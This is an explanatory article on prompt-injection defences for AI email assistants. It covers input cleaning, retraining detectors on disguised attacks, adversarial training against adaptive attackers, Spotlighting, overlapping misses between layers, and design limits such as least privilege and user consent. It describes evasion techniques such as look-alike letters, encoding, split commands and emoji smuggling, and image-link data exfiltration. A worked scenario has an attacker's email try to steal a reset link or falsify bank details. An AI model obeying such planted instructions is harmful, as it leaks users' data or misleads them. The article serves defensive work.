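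But cleaning can damage legitimate text, especially in languages other than English. Removing accents makes the French words for "sin" (*péché*) and "peach" (*pêche*) identical. Removing invisible characters would misspell some Persian words, which use one to separate their parts. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a Russian contract. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) therefore recommends separate rules for each script and a check for single words that mix scripts. This check would flag "password" spelled with one Cyrillic letter but not a paragraph entirely in Cyrillic, which is probably ordinary Russian.

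A reasonable compromise is to strip both copies of invisible characters that have no legitimate use, and to make the more destructive changes only to the classifier's copy.

Cleaning doesn't help against an attack written in ordinary words. The contest email from the stressed colleague called Nate would come out of all four steps unchanged. *Attacking Only Half the Data* also found that when an attack combined look-alike letters with changed words, cleaning restored 16% to 91% of the original detection, depending on the detector.

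### Retraining on altered attacks

Developers can also train the classifier on disguised attacks labelled as attacks, so that it learns to recognise them. Hackett and colleagues recommend doing this continually. Microsoft hasn't said which disguises it includes when it updates Prompt Shields.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested whether such training helps against kinds of attack the detector has not seen. Akhi built 5,441 artificial prompts and trained a detector from the same small language model that Protect AI used. In a conventional test, where the training and test prompts contained the same kinds of attack, the detector was 100% accurate. Akhi then withheld three kinds of attack from training: encoded or distorted text, commands split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. The detector still caught every planted instruction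 of the kinds it was trained on, but only 18.2% of the encoded or distorted ones.

Some kinds of attack withheld from training were easier to detect than others. The detector caught 88.1% of the split commands without having trained on any. A new family of attacks may resemble known ones closely enough to be caught, but a developer can't count on it.

Akhi then added 24 training examples, 15 encoded or distorted and 9 split, and tested the detector on 100 new attacks and 100 new harmless prompts. The new prompts used encodings and ways of splitting text that were not in the training data.

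| Text flagged as an attack | Before the 24 examples | After | Protect AI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded attacks | 23.3% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Harmless encoded text | 8.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% |
| Split attacks | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless split text | 23.3% | 64.7% | 12.0% |

The detector had learned to treat all encoded text as an attack, whatever it contains. All 24 added examples were malicious, so none showed it that encoded text can be harmless. Protect AI's second detector treated encoded text much the same way, so part of its resistance to disguise may also come from treating the disguise as suspicious. Each row covers only 50 artificial prompts, but a change from 8% to 91% is far too large to be due to chance.

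Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the text. A company might be willing to block every encoded passage in office email, where they are rare, but such a detector would be useless for software logs, where they are common.

The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples, altered in the same ways, to the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail trained this way on 38,729 altered texts, both harmful and safe. The developers used all eight kinds of alteration in training, so a good score on those eight doesn't show how the guardrail would handle a new kind. Shire and Kim studied a related remedy for false alarms, which is to train on harmless prompts with features typical of attacks.

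Detectors with high scores can also be fragile. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, examined how several small networks represent text internally as lists of numbers. The detectors scored almost perfectly, yet some disguised prompts lay very close to clean ones in these representations. This closeness is a warning sign rather than a demonstrated evasion, but it is a reason to keep testing a retrained classifier with new alterations.

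Cleaning and retraining can interfere with each other if a developer applies them carelessly. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on detecting AI-written text, found that cleaning the training data removed the disguises the detector was supposed to learn from. The final detector trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies.

### Training against an attacker who tries again

The most encouraging retraining results come from training the language model itself to ignore planted instructions. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in Meta-SecAlign, a model trained on simple, fixed injections. Meta-SecAlign resisted similar attacks well, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time.

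The researchers instead used a program to revise each training attack, making up to 240 attempts to find a strong version, and trained the model on the results. Across three adaptive attacks, this change cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5. When the researchers also used a new training objective, an attacker with 800 attempts per task could hijack the resulting model in 8.8% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The model did about as well as before on ordinary work.

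Microsoft could try something similar with Prompt Shields, since it can see the scores that guide such a search, but nobody has published such a result for the service. A customer who rents a closed model can't retrain it. Even 8.8% would be too high if one successful attack exposed a company's mailbox.

### Spotlighting

The Spotlighting option in Prompt Shields encodes documents in Base64 before the model receives them. According to Microsoft, it is off by default and increases the number of tokens a document uses, which can raise costs or push a large document over the input limit. Spotlighting changes how the model processes a document but doesn't affect whether the classifier detects an attack. In Microsoft's research, it cut the attack success rate on GPT models from over 50% to below 2%.

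### When both layers miss the same attack

Suppose the classifier misses 40% of attacks, and a company adds a second defence behind it that, tested alone, misses 10%. Together they miss 4% (40% × 10%) only if their misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past the classifier is no more likely than any other to get past the second defence.

The table shows what could happen to 1,000 attacks.

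| Relationship between the misses | Past the classifier | Past both layers |
|---|---|---|
| The layers never miss the same attack | 400 | 0 (0%) |
| The misses are independent | 400 | 40 (4%) |
| The second layer misses 20% of what the classifier passes | 400 | 80 (8%) |
| Every attack that beats the second layer also beats the classifier | 400 | 100 (10%) |

In the last row, the classifier adds no protection, because the second layer alone would have let through the same 100 attacks. To find out which row applies, the company has to test the second layer on the attacks the classifier missed.

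In an extreme case from the 2025 evasion study, emoji smuggling got every attack past every guardrail, so running all of the guardrails in sequence would still have caught nothing. Two classifiers that discard the same characters, or that learned from similar data, are likely to miss the same attacks. Cleaning the text or restricting the model's permissions is a better second layer than another classifier because it fails for different reasons.

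Chen and colleagues measured some of this overlap in BrowseSafe++, their study of hostile web pages. Fifteen models carried out tasks on pages with planted instructions and were separately asked whether those pages contained an attack. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the page in the separate test. Using the same model to check pages first would therefore have stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks, but it would have missed the rest.

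Checking the same page in several forms can also help. For GPT-OSS, an open model, 18.49% of the attacks it detected showed up in only one of three text versions of the page. But each extra check can add false alarms.

Some layers add little. *pikit* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for testing document attacks, tried simple detectors on 315 texts that contained injections. A detector that looked for suspicious patterns caught none, and one that looked for repetition caught 56. Nine methods of making the model itself more resistant did better, cutting attack success from 6.00% to 1.69% overall, though none reduced it to zero.

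An attacker who can retry will also search for attacks that every layer misses, and some teams in the email contest found them even with all the defences combined.

### Limits that hold after a miss

Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which may miss some attacks, and deterministic ones. Prompt Shields, Spotlighting and carefully written system messages are probabilistic. With a deterministic defence, the application's design guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

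The guarantee covers only the attack in question. Microsoft describes a flaw, reported by security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a model leaked data by displaying an image. The image's web address contained the stolen data, which the user's browser sent to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. Microsoft blocked the technique instead of trying to recognise every email that might request it, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. An attacker might still use another route, such as a tool that publishes text.

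Bob's assistant is an example of how such limits work together. Suppose Prompt Shields labels Eve's email harmless and the model tries to send the password-reset link to her website.

The first limit is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access it needs for the task. To summarise one thread, it needs to read only that thread. If the application enforces this outside the model, the assistant can't open the reset message, however persuasive Eve's email is. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers can restrict access in a similar way by labelling sensitive files and setting a policy that prevents Copilot from summarising them.

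The second is a block on outbound channels. The application can refuse to request any web address that isn't on an approved list, or to display outside images or links that the model has written. Even if the assistant obtained the reset link, it would have no direct way to send it to Eve.

The third is user consent for actions. If the developer later lets the assistant send messages, Bob should see the recipient and the full text before anything goes out. Microsoft uses this approach in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that consent makes a product less convenient. It also works only if Bob reads the requests, and he may stop if the assistant asks about every trivial step. The assistant should ask only before actions that could do serious damage, such as sending data outside the company, deleting files or making payments.

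These limits do little to stop Eve from using her email to distort the summary. For example, she could instruct the model to report that a supplier has changed its bank details. Bob may then pay the wrong account, even though no data leaves the company and the assistant takes no action. For facts like these, the application should show him the original message and its sender next to the summary, and his company should confirm new bank details by some route other than email.
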